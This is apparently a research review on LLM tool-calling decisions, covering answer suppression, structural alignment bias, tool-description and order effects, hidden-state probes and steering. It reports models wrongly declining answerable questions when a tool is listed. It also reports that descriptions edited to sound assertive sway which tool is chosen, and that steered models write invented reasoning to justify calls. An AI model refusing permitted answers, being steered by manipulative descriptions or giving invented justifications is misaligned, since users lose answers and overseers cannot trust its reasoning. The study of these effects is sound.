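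4. **Run every candidate on both groups.** Keep the temperature, tools and reply limits fixed. Use the same questions for each candidate and compare the answers one by one, because small differences between averages can be due to chance. With 200 hard questions and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a single score is almost 3 points.
5. **Work out the cost per saved call for each group.** Weight the groups by how often such questions occur in the product, then compare the result with $c/L$. Reject an instruction that saves money only by giving wrong answers to hard questions, unless those errors really are cheap.
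6. **Test the chosen instruction on new questions, and again whenever the model changes.** A sentence that corrected an older model's reluctance to use tools may make its successor call them too often.

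## How the presence, description and earlier use of a tool change the answer

A tool can affect a model's answer even without instructions on when to use it, because the prompt includes the tool's name, description and inputs. In a longer conversation, the prompt also includes earlier calls and their results.

### The same question with and without a tool

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested whether listing an unneeded tool makes a model worse at questions it can already answer. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten domains, with one tool per domain. One question in each pair needs the tool. The other is on a neighbouring topic, and the model should be able to answer it from memory. Four of the domains give an idea of the pairs:

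| Tool | Question that needs it | Question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Current weather lookup | What is the current weather in Paris? | Which atmospheric layer contains most weather? |
| Definite integration | Evaluate $\int_0^2 x^2\,dx$ | Find the indefinite integral of $x^2$ |
| Place data lookup | What is the current population of Nagpur? | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Unit conversion | Convert 5 miles to kilometres | How many metres are in one kilometre? |

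Six models answered the second kind of question in three conditions: with no tool listed, with the tool listed, and with the tool listed and an earlier exchange in which the model had used it for the other question in the pair. The prompt didn't tell the models to use or avoid the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, graded the replies.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool listed | Called, tool listed | Correct, after an earlier call | Called, after an earlier call |
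|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

Averaged over the six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the prompt listed the tool. Flash-Lite lost about three quarters of its correct answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost a third. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed. The size of a model doesn't predict the effect, since GPT-OSS 20B is much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

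### Answers lost without a call

Flash-Lite gave 497 correct answers with no tool listed, and 380 of those became wrong when the tool was listed. It called the tool in only 39 of the 500 runs, so at least 341 of the 380 failures happened without a call, and unneeded calls can't explain the result. Grok 4.1 Fast called its tool in 80 runs and still answered every question correctly.

One question that Flash-Lite failed only when a tool was listed has the answer "anemometer", the instrument that measures wind speed. The model named it when no tool was listed, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather lookup was listed. Paturi and colleagues use the term "answer suppression" for a model's failure to give an answer that it gives correctly when no tool is listed.

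The mismatch rate can't detect this failure. Flash-Lite can answer the anemometer question without the tool and didn't call it, so the mismatch rate counts its choice as correct even though the user got no answer. A benchmark that only checks whether a model avoids calling an unsuitable tool would also give Flash-Lite about 92%.

Llama 3.3 70B failed in a different way. It called the tool in 380 runs and lost 289 answers, so at least 169 of the losses came in runs where it called the tool. On the questions that needed the tool, it made a call every time but got only 35% right. Llama may therefore have had a general problem turning tool results into answers in this setup, which would explain some of the losses that look like suppression.

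### Other possible causes of the drop

The four large drops are too big to be due to chance. The smallest is 34 points, while the standard error of a score between 20% and 70% on 500 questions is about 2 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and each model answered each question only once per condition, but these limitations matter more for the small changes discussed below.

The grading is also unlikely to be the cause, because the same judge accepted 98% of the replies given without a tool, and a reply that declines to answer is easy to recognise. Still, the paper mentions no answer key, so the judge apparently had to know the answers itself, and it graded its own replies along with those of two sibling models.

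The wording of the prompt is harder to rule out, because the paper omits its system prompt, tool definitions and decoding settings, promising to release them with the code on acceptance. If the system prompt introduced the model as a weather assistant, Flash-Lite's refusal would look more like following instructions than a misunderstanding. The researchers changed only the tool's presence between the first two conditions, so a line like that can't have caused the drop alone. But the line and the tool could have caused it together, and a tool description containing the word "only" might have the same effect.

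Some of the tools also come close to answering the questions they supposedly can't. A unit converter can convert one kilometre to metres, and it would be reasonable to assume that a place lookup returns a country's capital. Paturi and colleagues suggest that models lose the most answers where the tool's function is closest to the question, as with definite and indefinite integrals. Integration has the lowest median score (37%), followed by geography (38%). But measurement has the highest (91%), although unit conversion is about as close to its questions as a tool could be. Perhaps closeness does harm only when the tool almost covers the question but can't answer it.

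All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Each prompt also listed only one tool, but products often list many. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* reports that connecting more tools to an agent can reduce its performance, though the drop may also come from other problems, such as picking the wrong tool.

### How an earlier call affects the next answer

In this test, all six models made fewer unneeded calls after an earlier call than without one. Llama's call rate fell from 76% to 53%, and Grok's from 16% to under 3%. The earlier call was for a question that suited the tool, so it may have shown the models what the tool was for.

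The models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool was present. An earlier call to the tool restored 410 of these, but the models then lost another 232 that they had kept when the tool was merely present. Paturi and colleagues conclude that an earlier call helps the models whose answers the tool's presence harmed most and harms those it affected least.

The second half of that conclusion is weak. If the earlier call had no effect, a changed answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The difference $b - c$ between the number of answers that became right ($b$) and the number that became wrong ($c$) would then have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$.

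| Model | Recovered | Newly lost | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99 | 21 | +78 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 81 | −17 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 86 | −12 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 165 | 31 | +134 | 14 |

Flash-Lite and Llama clearly improved. The declines for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are small enough to be due to chance. Together, those two models changed more than 300 answers, but if the software sampled their replies, some answers would have changed in a second run of the same prompt. Measuring how many would require repeated runs.

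The improvement may not come from the call itself either, because the conversation with an earlier call also contains an earlier question and answer. A model that has just answered one question may be more likely to answer the next, as GPT-4o-mini was in tests by Xie and colleagues. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another condition in which the model answers the earlier question without a tool.

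### Telling the model that a tool doesn't limit it

The prompt can correct a model that treats the tool as the limit of what it may discuss. Paturi and colleagues added an instruction explaining that tools are optional and don't restrict the model's general knowledge. It told the model to use a tool only when the question specifically needs the external information, and otherwise to answer directly instead of refusing or forcing the question into the tool's format. They describe the instruction as one sentence, but it has four, and they didn't test them separately.

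| Model | Correct, tool not needed | Called, tool needed | Correct, tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 85.8% → 90.0% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 98.2% → 98.6% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 94.4% → 72.4% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 99.6% → 89.8% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
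| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |

On the questions that don't need the tool, the average score rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Flash-Lite still failed on more than a third of these questions. The gains persisted after an earlier call, with an average of 88.1%.

Most of the drop in needed calls came from two models whose answers to the other questions barely improved or got worse. On the 500 questions that needed the tool, GPT-OSS 20B made 110 fewer calls and Grok made 49 fewer. On the other questions, GPT-OSS 20B gained three correct answers and Grok lost 12. The same wording had very different effects on different models, as did the instruction to use tools sparingly in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*.

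The last column of the table is less reliable than the call rates because the judge had only the question and the reply, so it could not check facts such as the current weather in Paris. If the scores are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6 points on the questions that needed the tool without making fewer calls, so the instruction must have changed how it used the results. It gained 27.8 points on the other questions, so the instruction would raise its overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 76% of questions needed the tool (27.8 / (27.8 + 8.6) ≈ 0.76).

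Llama's score on questions that needed the tool rose by 52 points, while its call rate stayed near 100%. This suggests that Llama's problem was partly what it did after a call. The instruction doesn't cover how to use a result, so it isn't clear why it helped.

### Questions that fit the wrong tool

Flash-Lite mostly declined to answer when the tool didn't suit the question. Other models call the unsuitable tool instead, especially when the question supplies a value for each of its inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, call this structural alignment bias. In their example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only tool available checks Nintendo Switch games. The question supplies the title and region that the tool takes, but the model should not call it.

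The researchers call a question and a tool structurally aligned when each detail in the question matches exactly one input of the tool and no input is left over. They built a dataset, SABEval, to separate structural alignment from relevance. They turned tools from existing benchmarks into 101 templates with a blank for the kind of thing the tool handles, such as "basketball player". Filling the blank in different ways produced sets of tools with identical inputs but different purposes. They paired questions written for one tool with another tool from the same set, which gave 5,050 cases in which any call is an error.

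The researchers measured how often a model's most probable first token was the one that starts a tool call, which is the call rate under greedy decoding. They tested three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off and two 8-billion-parameter models that other developers had trained for tool use. When a question came with a randomly chosen tool, no model called it more than 0.16% of the time. On SABEval, the rates ranged from 10.5% to 41.9%. Adding up to four more inputs to each tool, with matching details in the questions, raised the highest rate to 90.4%.

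Random tools differ from the SABEval tools in topic as well as in inputs, so this comparison doesn't show that the inputs are responsible. A second experiment is better evidence, because it kept the question and the tool's purpose fixed and changed one input at a time. These are the call rates for two of the models:

| Tool's inputs | Example | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match the question | title, region | 53.4% | 62.2% |
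| One extra input | title, region, whether to include add-ons | 46.2% | 55.4% |
| One input removed | title | 26.1% | 41.5% |
| One input replaced | title, whether to include add-ons | 23.2% | 34.5% |

Replacing one input cut the call rate roughly in half, so the fit matters. But the models still called the altered tools far more often than random ones, which may be because the other inputs matched or because the tool's topic was close to the question. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on structural fit instead of recognising relevance is therefore too strong. Qwen3-8B also rejected about two thirds of the unsuitable tools in the original dataset, even though every input matched.

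The researchers also tested whether the model called the tool simply because its text shared wording with the question. They moved details from the question into the tool's description and removed the matching inputs. For example, a tool that recommended sandals and had an input for gender became a tool that recommended sandals for men. This made the tool's text more similar to the question, but moving four inputs lowered Qwen3-8B's call rate from 83% to 57%, so similar wording alone doesn't produce the calls.

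Switching on reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. On a smaller sample, it lowered Qwen3-8B's call rate from 47.2% to 30.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 50.8% to 29.2%. Adding the line "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the prompt lowered the call rates of all three Qwen3 models (Qwen3-14B's fell from 41% to 24% on the test questions) but made almost no difference to the two models trained for tool use.

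SABEval tests only tools that can't help, so Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the bias also applies to tools the model doesn't need. If it does, calculators and search engines would be especially affected, because their single text input can accept almost any sum or question. That might contribute to the unneeded calls described in earlier sections.

This test is also in tension with the one by Paturi and colleagues. One of the correct refusals in SABEval is a reply that the model can "only provide the current price for a game on the PlayStation platform". Flash-Lite's reply to the anemometer question has almost the same form but was a failure. A model should decline when the user needs live data that no listed tool can supply, but it should answer when it can do so from memory. Training or prompting a model to decline whenever its tools don't fit could reduce failures to decline in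 the first case and increase wrong refusals in the second, so the test should include both kinds of question.

### Names, descriptions and order

When two tools do the same job, a model can choose between them only by their listed text and position. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a tool's developer can influence this choice. They gave models two such tools, edited the description of one and counted how often the models used each.

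*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an earlier version of the work, reports that adding assertive language to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times, although none of the edits improved the tool itself. If a model always picks exactly one of the two tools, a ratio of seven to one means that the edited tool gets about 88% of the calls, and eleven to one means about 92%.

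A tool's position matters almost as much as its description. When the two tools were identical, GPT-4.1 used the one in the favoured position 80.2% of the time and the other 13.6%. A tester who edits a description without also swapping the order of the tools could easily mistake one effect for the other.

*BiasBusters* (2025) examines the same problem in marketplaces where several providers offer equivalent tools. The paper notes that a model may keep choosing a slow or unreliable service because of its name or description, which costs the user money and puts other providers at a disadvantage. The seven models it tested either fixed on one provider or favoured tools that appeared earlier in the prompt.

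These experiments show which tool a model picks, not whether it would have done better to answer directly. An instruction in the description to use a tool whenever possible would probably also increase unneeded calls, since the description is part of the same prompt as the developer's instructions. But a preference between two tools can be very strong without affecting whether the model calls a tool at all. To test for this effect, researchers would need to give the model questions it can answer alone, list one tool, and change only that tool's description.

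Descriptions also affect whether a call works. Hallinan and colleagues replaced function names with meaningless ones and removed parts of the documentation. When GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had a tool's description but no information about its inputs, they repeatedly called the tool with no inputs and scored zero. With complete documentation, the score was 0.95. The description alone was enough to prompt a call, so a tester who looked only at the call rate would miss the problem.

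### Worked examples in the prompt

Before developers routinely trained models to call tools, they often showed them how with worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) tested this method in 342 experiments. They compared five ways of using a search engine or calculator across four models and four sets of questions, with three, five or seven examples.

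The tools generally didn't help. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the best average score came from a method without tools. In six of those ten, the best method showed the model the same examples of tool calls but disabled the tool, so the model had to write the tool's result itself. The examples may have helped by showing the model how to break a question into steps. If tool use had been compared only with a plain prompt, that benefit would have looked like an effect of the tool. Most of the failures with tools came from badly written calls. Jacovi (2024), in *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, adds that some methods cost up to ten times as much as using no tools.

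These results are mainly of historical interest because they come from models, such as GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM, that were not trained on the call formats current models use. Current models can already write a call, so an example in the prompt matters more as a guide to when to make one.

More recently, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B one worked example of a correct refusal, with the full tool definition, the question and the reply declining to call the tool. The call rate on SABEval rose from 30.4% with no example to 63.7%, although the example should have discouraged wrong calls. When they described the same kind of refusal in a sentence instead, the rate was 30.5%.

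Liu and colleagues suggest that the full example made the model attend more to whether the question matched the inputs. Alternatively, a second tool definition in the prompt may make the model more likely to call a tool, whatever the example shows. They chose one example at random for one model, so a different example might have had a smaller effect. Even so, an example of not calling a tool won't necessarily reduce calls. Paturi and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with fewer unneeded calls after earlier calls.

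### Controls for a fair test

To find out whether a tool's presence changes an answer, a tester needs the same question with no tool listed. Without that run, it is impossible to tell a suppressed answer from one the model never knew. Other runs help to identify the cause:

| Run | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool listed, model free to choose | Same question, no tool listed | The total effect of listing the tool |
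| Tool listed, calls blocked | Same question, no tool listed | How the tool's description changes a direct answer |
| Unrelated tool listed | Related tool listed | Whether a close topic or matching inputs make the effect worse |
| Earlier question answered with a call | Earlier question answered without one | The effect of the earlier call, apart from the longer conversation |
| Question that needs the tool, with a new instruction | Same question, without the instruction | What the instruction costs in needed calls |

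In the run with no tool, the system prompt must not mention the tool either, or the model may still decline. On commercial services that add their own text to requests with tools, the first comparison also measures the effect of that text. For the run with blocked calls, the tester should mask the tool token instead of using OpenAI's `none` setting, so that the tool's description stays in the prompt.

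Jacovi and colleagues recommend that a model tested without a tool be allowed to use whatever method works best for it. If it has to follow a format designed for tool calls, it may do worse than it otherwise would, which makes the tool look more useful than it is. They also recommend testing several models and several sets of examples, because the best method in their study varied between models.

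For each reply, the tester should record whether the answer was right and whether the model made a valid call, declined to answer or wrote a broken call. Using a written answer key and a judge that isn't one of the tested models removes most doubts about grading. If the prompt lists several tools, the tester should repeat the runs with the tools in a different order.

Repeating the tool-listed run unchanged shows how many answers vary on their own. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 145 of 500 answers changed between the conditions before and after an earlier call. With that many changes, the standard deviation of the net change is about 12 answers, or 2.4 points, so a difference of 3 points on a single run of each question could easily be chance.

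## Reading the decision from hidden states and correcting it

When a model is asked whether it needs a tool, its yes-or-no answer is unreliable. Its hidden states, the numbers it computes before writing its first word, predict the need better. Researchers have used them to predict which questions a model will get wrong without a tool, to switch tool calls on and off, and to override the model's choice.

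### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and a probe makes its prediction from these numbers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* builds one for tool necessity on its When2Tool tasks:

1. Have the model answer 900 training tasks without tools. Label a task 0 if the answer is right (tool unnecessary) and 1 if it is wrong (tool necessary).
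2. Run the model once over each prompt and save the hidden states at the last token, just before the reply begins. Qwen3-4B has 37 sets of 2,560 numbers there, or 94,720 numbers per task.
3. Fit a logistic regression. It gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability, $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that maps any value to between 0 and 1.
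4. Test the classifier on 2,250 tasks that it did not see in training. With 94,720 weights and 900 examples, it could fit the training tasks perfectly by chance, so only this test counts.

The AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random task that needs the tool above a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely yes-or-no predictions match yes-or-no labels:

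$$\text{MCC} = \frac{s - qr}{\sqrt{q(1-q)\,r(1-r)}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of questions that the probe marks as needing the tool, $r$ is the share that actually need it, and $s$ is the share that the probe correctly marks as needing it. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. MCC is useful when one label is much more common than the other. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only 14% of the arithmetic problems, so a probe that always predicts "unnecessary" would be right 86% of the time, but its MCC would count as 0.

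### Need is readable before the reply begins

On When2Tool, the probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models and classified 85% to 89% of the test tasks correctly. With 90 training tasks instead of 900, the AUROCs were still between 0.81 and 0.89. The probes for the two Llama models that stopped making valid calls when told to reason first had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94, so the hidden states contained the information the probes needed even when the written reasoning led to no call.

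Cheng and colleagues trained probes on their ten-run labels, at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. For most models, the MCC passed 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers on arithmetic, but at far fewer positions on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-70B's necessity probes reached 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA.

These figures compare well with the models' own behaviour. If each call is treated as a prediction that the tool is necessary, the MCC calculated from the arithmetic counts is 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, 0.16 for Qwen3-4B, 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.07 for Llama-3.2-3B. The probes had an advantage, though, because they learned from thousands of labelled examples and the models got none.

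### Switching calls on and off

Another kind of probe, an action probe, predicts whether the model will call the tool, whether or not it needs to. For Llama-3.1-70B, action probes reached an MCC of 0.4 at 99% of positions on arithmetic and 90% on TruthfulQA. The weights of an action probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, from "no call" to "call". Activation steering adds a multiple of that direction to the hidden state while the model runs.

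Cheng and colleagues steered two models on questions where their choices had been wrong, towards a call if they had missed one and away from it if they had made an unneeded one. These are the shares of wrong choices that flipped:

| Model | Questions | Unneeded calls removed | Missed calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 94.5% | 100% |
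| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 97.0% | 66.2% |

The researchers already knew which choices were wrong and which way to push, so the experiment tests whether the direction controls tool calls but doesn't provide a way to fix wrong choices. They also tried several steering strengths and report no comparison with a random direction, which matters because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model.

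Gong and colleagues recorded Qwen3-8B's hidden states at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, for coding requests that begin with verbs such as "write" and for the same requests with verbs such as "discuss". They then took the average difference between the two sets. Adding this vector made the model call the tool on every held-out "discuss" request. A rescaled version of the vector also switched calls on and off for web search, database queries and email in all 300 test pairs, while a random vector of the same length changed none.

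The vector had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it removed 37% of calls. The random vector changed at most 1.5% of choices. The method also worked on six other models, though less well on Granite-3.3-8B, where it flipped 43% of choices in the search, database and email tests.

Gong and colleagues also found that the part of the prompt showing the format for a call made Qwen3-8B almost certain to call the tool, even when the prompt contained only that part and a request for a discussion. Without that part, the model almost never called the tool. Verbs such as "discuss" then activate features that make a call less likely. When they switched off the five strongest of these features, out of about 655,000, the model called the tool on 25.5% of requests for analysis.

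So there is good evidence that a compact internal state controls whether the model calls a tool. This doesn't show that the state tracks whether the model needs the tool, because changing "write" to "discuss" changes what the user wants but not whether the model can do the work alone.

### When a reasoning model's choice becomes readable

Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probes predicted tool calls before any reasoning, also found that prediction got worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered by the end. To test whether the early signal affects the choice, they steered the two models along it. At the strongest settings, this flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

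The model's written reasoning often changed to fit the steering. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play songs. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In most cases where steering produced a new call, two AI judges agreed that the model's reasoning included invented support for the call or dismissed an obstacle to it.

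This doesn't show that the model had decided whether to call a tool before it started to reason. The researchers computed the direction from hidden states that precede the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its reply. Steering that continues through hundreds of tokens of reasoning can change the choice at any point. That may also be why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on (up to 62% of choices) than with it off (up to 29%).

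Other work finds that the decision comes later. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) trained detectors for unneeded tool calls by Qwen3 models with reasoning on. For Qwen3-4B, average precision, which is 1 when a detector ranks every real case above all the others, rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. Unneeded calls are harder to detect than calls in general. The prompt often makes clear whether a tool fits the request, but whether the model will call one it doesn't need may depend on how the reasoning goes.

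*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies whether a model should speak up or stay silent, compares a probe on the hidden states with a classifier trained only on the input text. With reasoning off, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and the text classifier 0.621, so the hidden states predicted the decision much better than the text did. With reasoning on, the hidden states from before the reasoning added little to what the text already predicted. Some requests reveal the likely action in their wording, so a high AUROC before the reasoning starts is hard to interpret without a text-only baseline.

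### Does the model know that it needs the tool?

Cheng and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model recognises that it needs a tool but does not call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* makes the same claim in its title. Both papers show that a probe predicts whether a tool is needed better than the model's behaviour does, but this result alone does not establish that the model knows it needs one.

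The probes may be detecting how hard the question looks. Hard tasks in When2Tool have trillion-scale numbers, invented place names or long programs, all visible in the prompt. The probes also reached AUROCs of 0.83 or more within each difficulty level, so they weren't only separating easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixes 15 environments, and a probe could still score well by learning, for example, that a model usually fails at hashing and usually succeeds at simple dates.

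The researchers tested part of this objection by training a second probe for Qwen3-4B to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own results. They then used each probe to decide when to discourage a call. At one setting, the necessity probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469. At another, the difficulty probe gave 85.5% with 0.644 calls. Interpolating between the necessity probe's results gives about 89% accuracy for the same number of calls. The model's own results therefore add useful information, but the difficulty probe also had a third fewer training examples and none of medium difficulty. The researchers say the comparison doesn't establish that the necessity probe is independent of surface cues.

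A stronger test would use questions that one model can answer and another can't. The wording is the same for both models, so a probe that relies only on the wording couldn't predict which one would fail.

Even if the hidden states hold more information than the wording, the model may not use it. A probe is trained on the correct labels, so it can find a pattern that plays no part in the model's choice. The model that tried to name Norlandia's capital had such a signal, since it could tell invented countries from real ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their result for necessity is only correlational. They steered only along the action direction because, they argue, a model's belief about need can't be observed in its output. Steering along the necessity direction could still show whether that signal affects tool calls.

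Their main internal evidence for the gap comes from comparing the weights of the necessity and action probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In some middle layers, the two directions partly aligned, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic. At the last token and in the late layers, which determine the next word, they were nearly perpendicular. For Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity in the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

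Chance alone would produce nearly perpendicular directions. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this is about 0.011, and the measured values are within two and a half standard deviations of zero. The result fits the claim that need has little direct influence on the call, but the researchers had already found that need and action often disagree, so there was little reason to expect probes for the two to align. Training two necessity probes on separate halves of the data would be a useful check. If their directions also had a low similarity to each other, the measure would provide little evidence about how the model works.

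Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the necessity probe was right when the model chose wrongly. It usually was, so they attribute most of the errors to the step between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it. This result follows largely from the probe's accuracy. On held-out arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's choices disagreed with the labels 41.6% of the time, and a necessity probe's predictions disagreed 9.4% of the time. Even if all the probe's errors fell on problems where the model also chose wrongly, the probe would be right on at least 32 of those 41.6 points, or 77% of the wrong choices. Any accurate predictor of need would give the same pattern, even one that didn't use the model's hidden states. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 35%.

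The evidence supports a narrower claim, that hidden states contain information about likely failure and that acting on it would improve the model's choices. A developer can use that information whether or not it counts as knowledge. However, a probe that relies on surface cues may fail on new kinds of question.

### Opening the reply with a sentence about the tool

Probe&Prefill, the method from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, acts on the probe's prediction by writing the start of the reply:

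1. Run the model over the prompt as usual and read the hidden states at the last token.
2. Apply the probe to get $p$, its estimate that the tool is necessary. Steps 1 and 2 add less than a millisecond.
3. If $p$ is below a cutoff, start the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, start it with "I need to use a tool for this question."
4. Let the model continue. It can still do the opposite of what the sentence says.

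With a cutoff of 0.5, the method reduced calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points compared with no instruction. That is about 3.6 points per saved call, against 18 for the instruction to use tools sparingly. The results vary a good deal by model:

| Model | Calls on 2,250 tasks | Change in calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 → 2,128 | −21% | 88.2% → 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 → 1,309 | −38% | 89.2% → 88.5% |
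| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 → 1,227 | −45% | 93.7% → 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 → 1,155 | −52% | 94.1% → 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 → 2,381 | −36% | 79.5% → 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 → 2,871 | −34% | 83.1% → 88.3% |

Llama-3.3-70B's improvement probably has little to do with the probe. Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 makes many more replies open with the sentence about answering directly, but the model's calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, and its accuracy stayed between 88% and 89%. Either opening sentence seems to have helped, perhaps by stopping repeated calls. The opening sentences themselves seem to have harmed Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy was below 70% even at a cutoff of 0.1, where the method recommends the most calls.

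The researchers also tried a stricter version that starts either the call or the final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B with a cutoff of 0.3, this reduced calls by 20% and accuracy by only 1.6 points. For Qwen3-4B with a cutoff of 0.5, accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 88.5% for the sentence. According to the paper, the strict version prevents the model from overriding a mistaken probe. But it makes the model write its final answer before it has done any reasoning.

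If $p$ accurately estimated the chance that the model fails without the tool, and the tool were always right, the best cutoff would be $c/L$, the cost of a call divided by the loss from a wrong answer. The cutoffs in the paper can't be read this way, because the paper halves the probe's raw score before converting it to a probability, which moves every estimate towards 0.5.

On chained tasks, a new probe at its best cutoff reduced the four Qwen models' tool calls by 34% to 93% but increased the two Llama models' calls. Llama-3.3-70B, which had called tools too rarely, went from 985 calls to 1,789, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

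The paper also reports up to 56% fewer searches without loss of accuracy when Qwen3-4B answered questions from existing search benchmarks. The largest reduction came on questions that combine facts from several pages, where searches fell from 670 to 297 and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. A one-line instruction telling the model that search was mandatory achieved most of this reduction, with 312 searches and 36.0% accuracy. With only 250 questions and the best cutoff chosen after seeing the results, a three-point difference in accuracy could be chance.

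### Forcing or blocking the call

Cheng and colleagues let the probe decide outright. If it predicts that the tool is necessary, the software forces the token that starts a call. If not, the software masks that token, and the model has to answer directly. The table shows mismatch rates on held-out questions, next to the rate for never calling on the full set:

| Model | Questions | Own choices | Probe decides | Never calling |
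|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's result on arithmetic is better evidence for the probe than the drop from 41.6% to 9.4%, because neither fixed policy comes close to 14.8%. The drop is the most striking result, but removing the calculator would have achieved most of it.

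With this method, the mismatch rate equals the probe's error rate, because the probe decides whether the model calls a tool. The paper doesn't report whether the final answers improved. A forced call helps only if the model writes a sensible expression or query and uses the result. A developer who worries more about missed calls than unneeded ones can lower the probe's cutoff.

### Spending a limited number of calls

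A developer who can allow tool calls on only some questions can rank the questions by the probe's score. *To Call or Not to Call* trains a small neural network, called a latent need estimator, on the hidden state at the last token and last layer. It gives the available calls to the questions with the highest predicted need. The paper compares this with letting the model decide when to call and keeping only its first calls, up to the limit.

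The table gives scores on the 500 names and terms when the model could search for at most 40% of them. The column for random questions is calculated from each model's scores with no search and with required search.

| Model | Model's own first calls | Random 40% | Highest predicted need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
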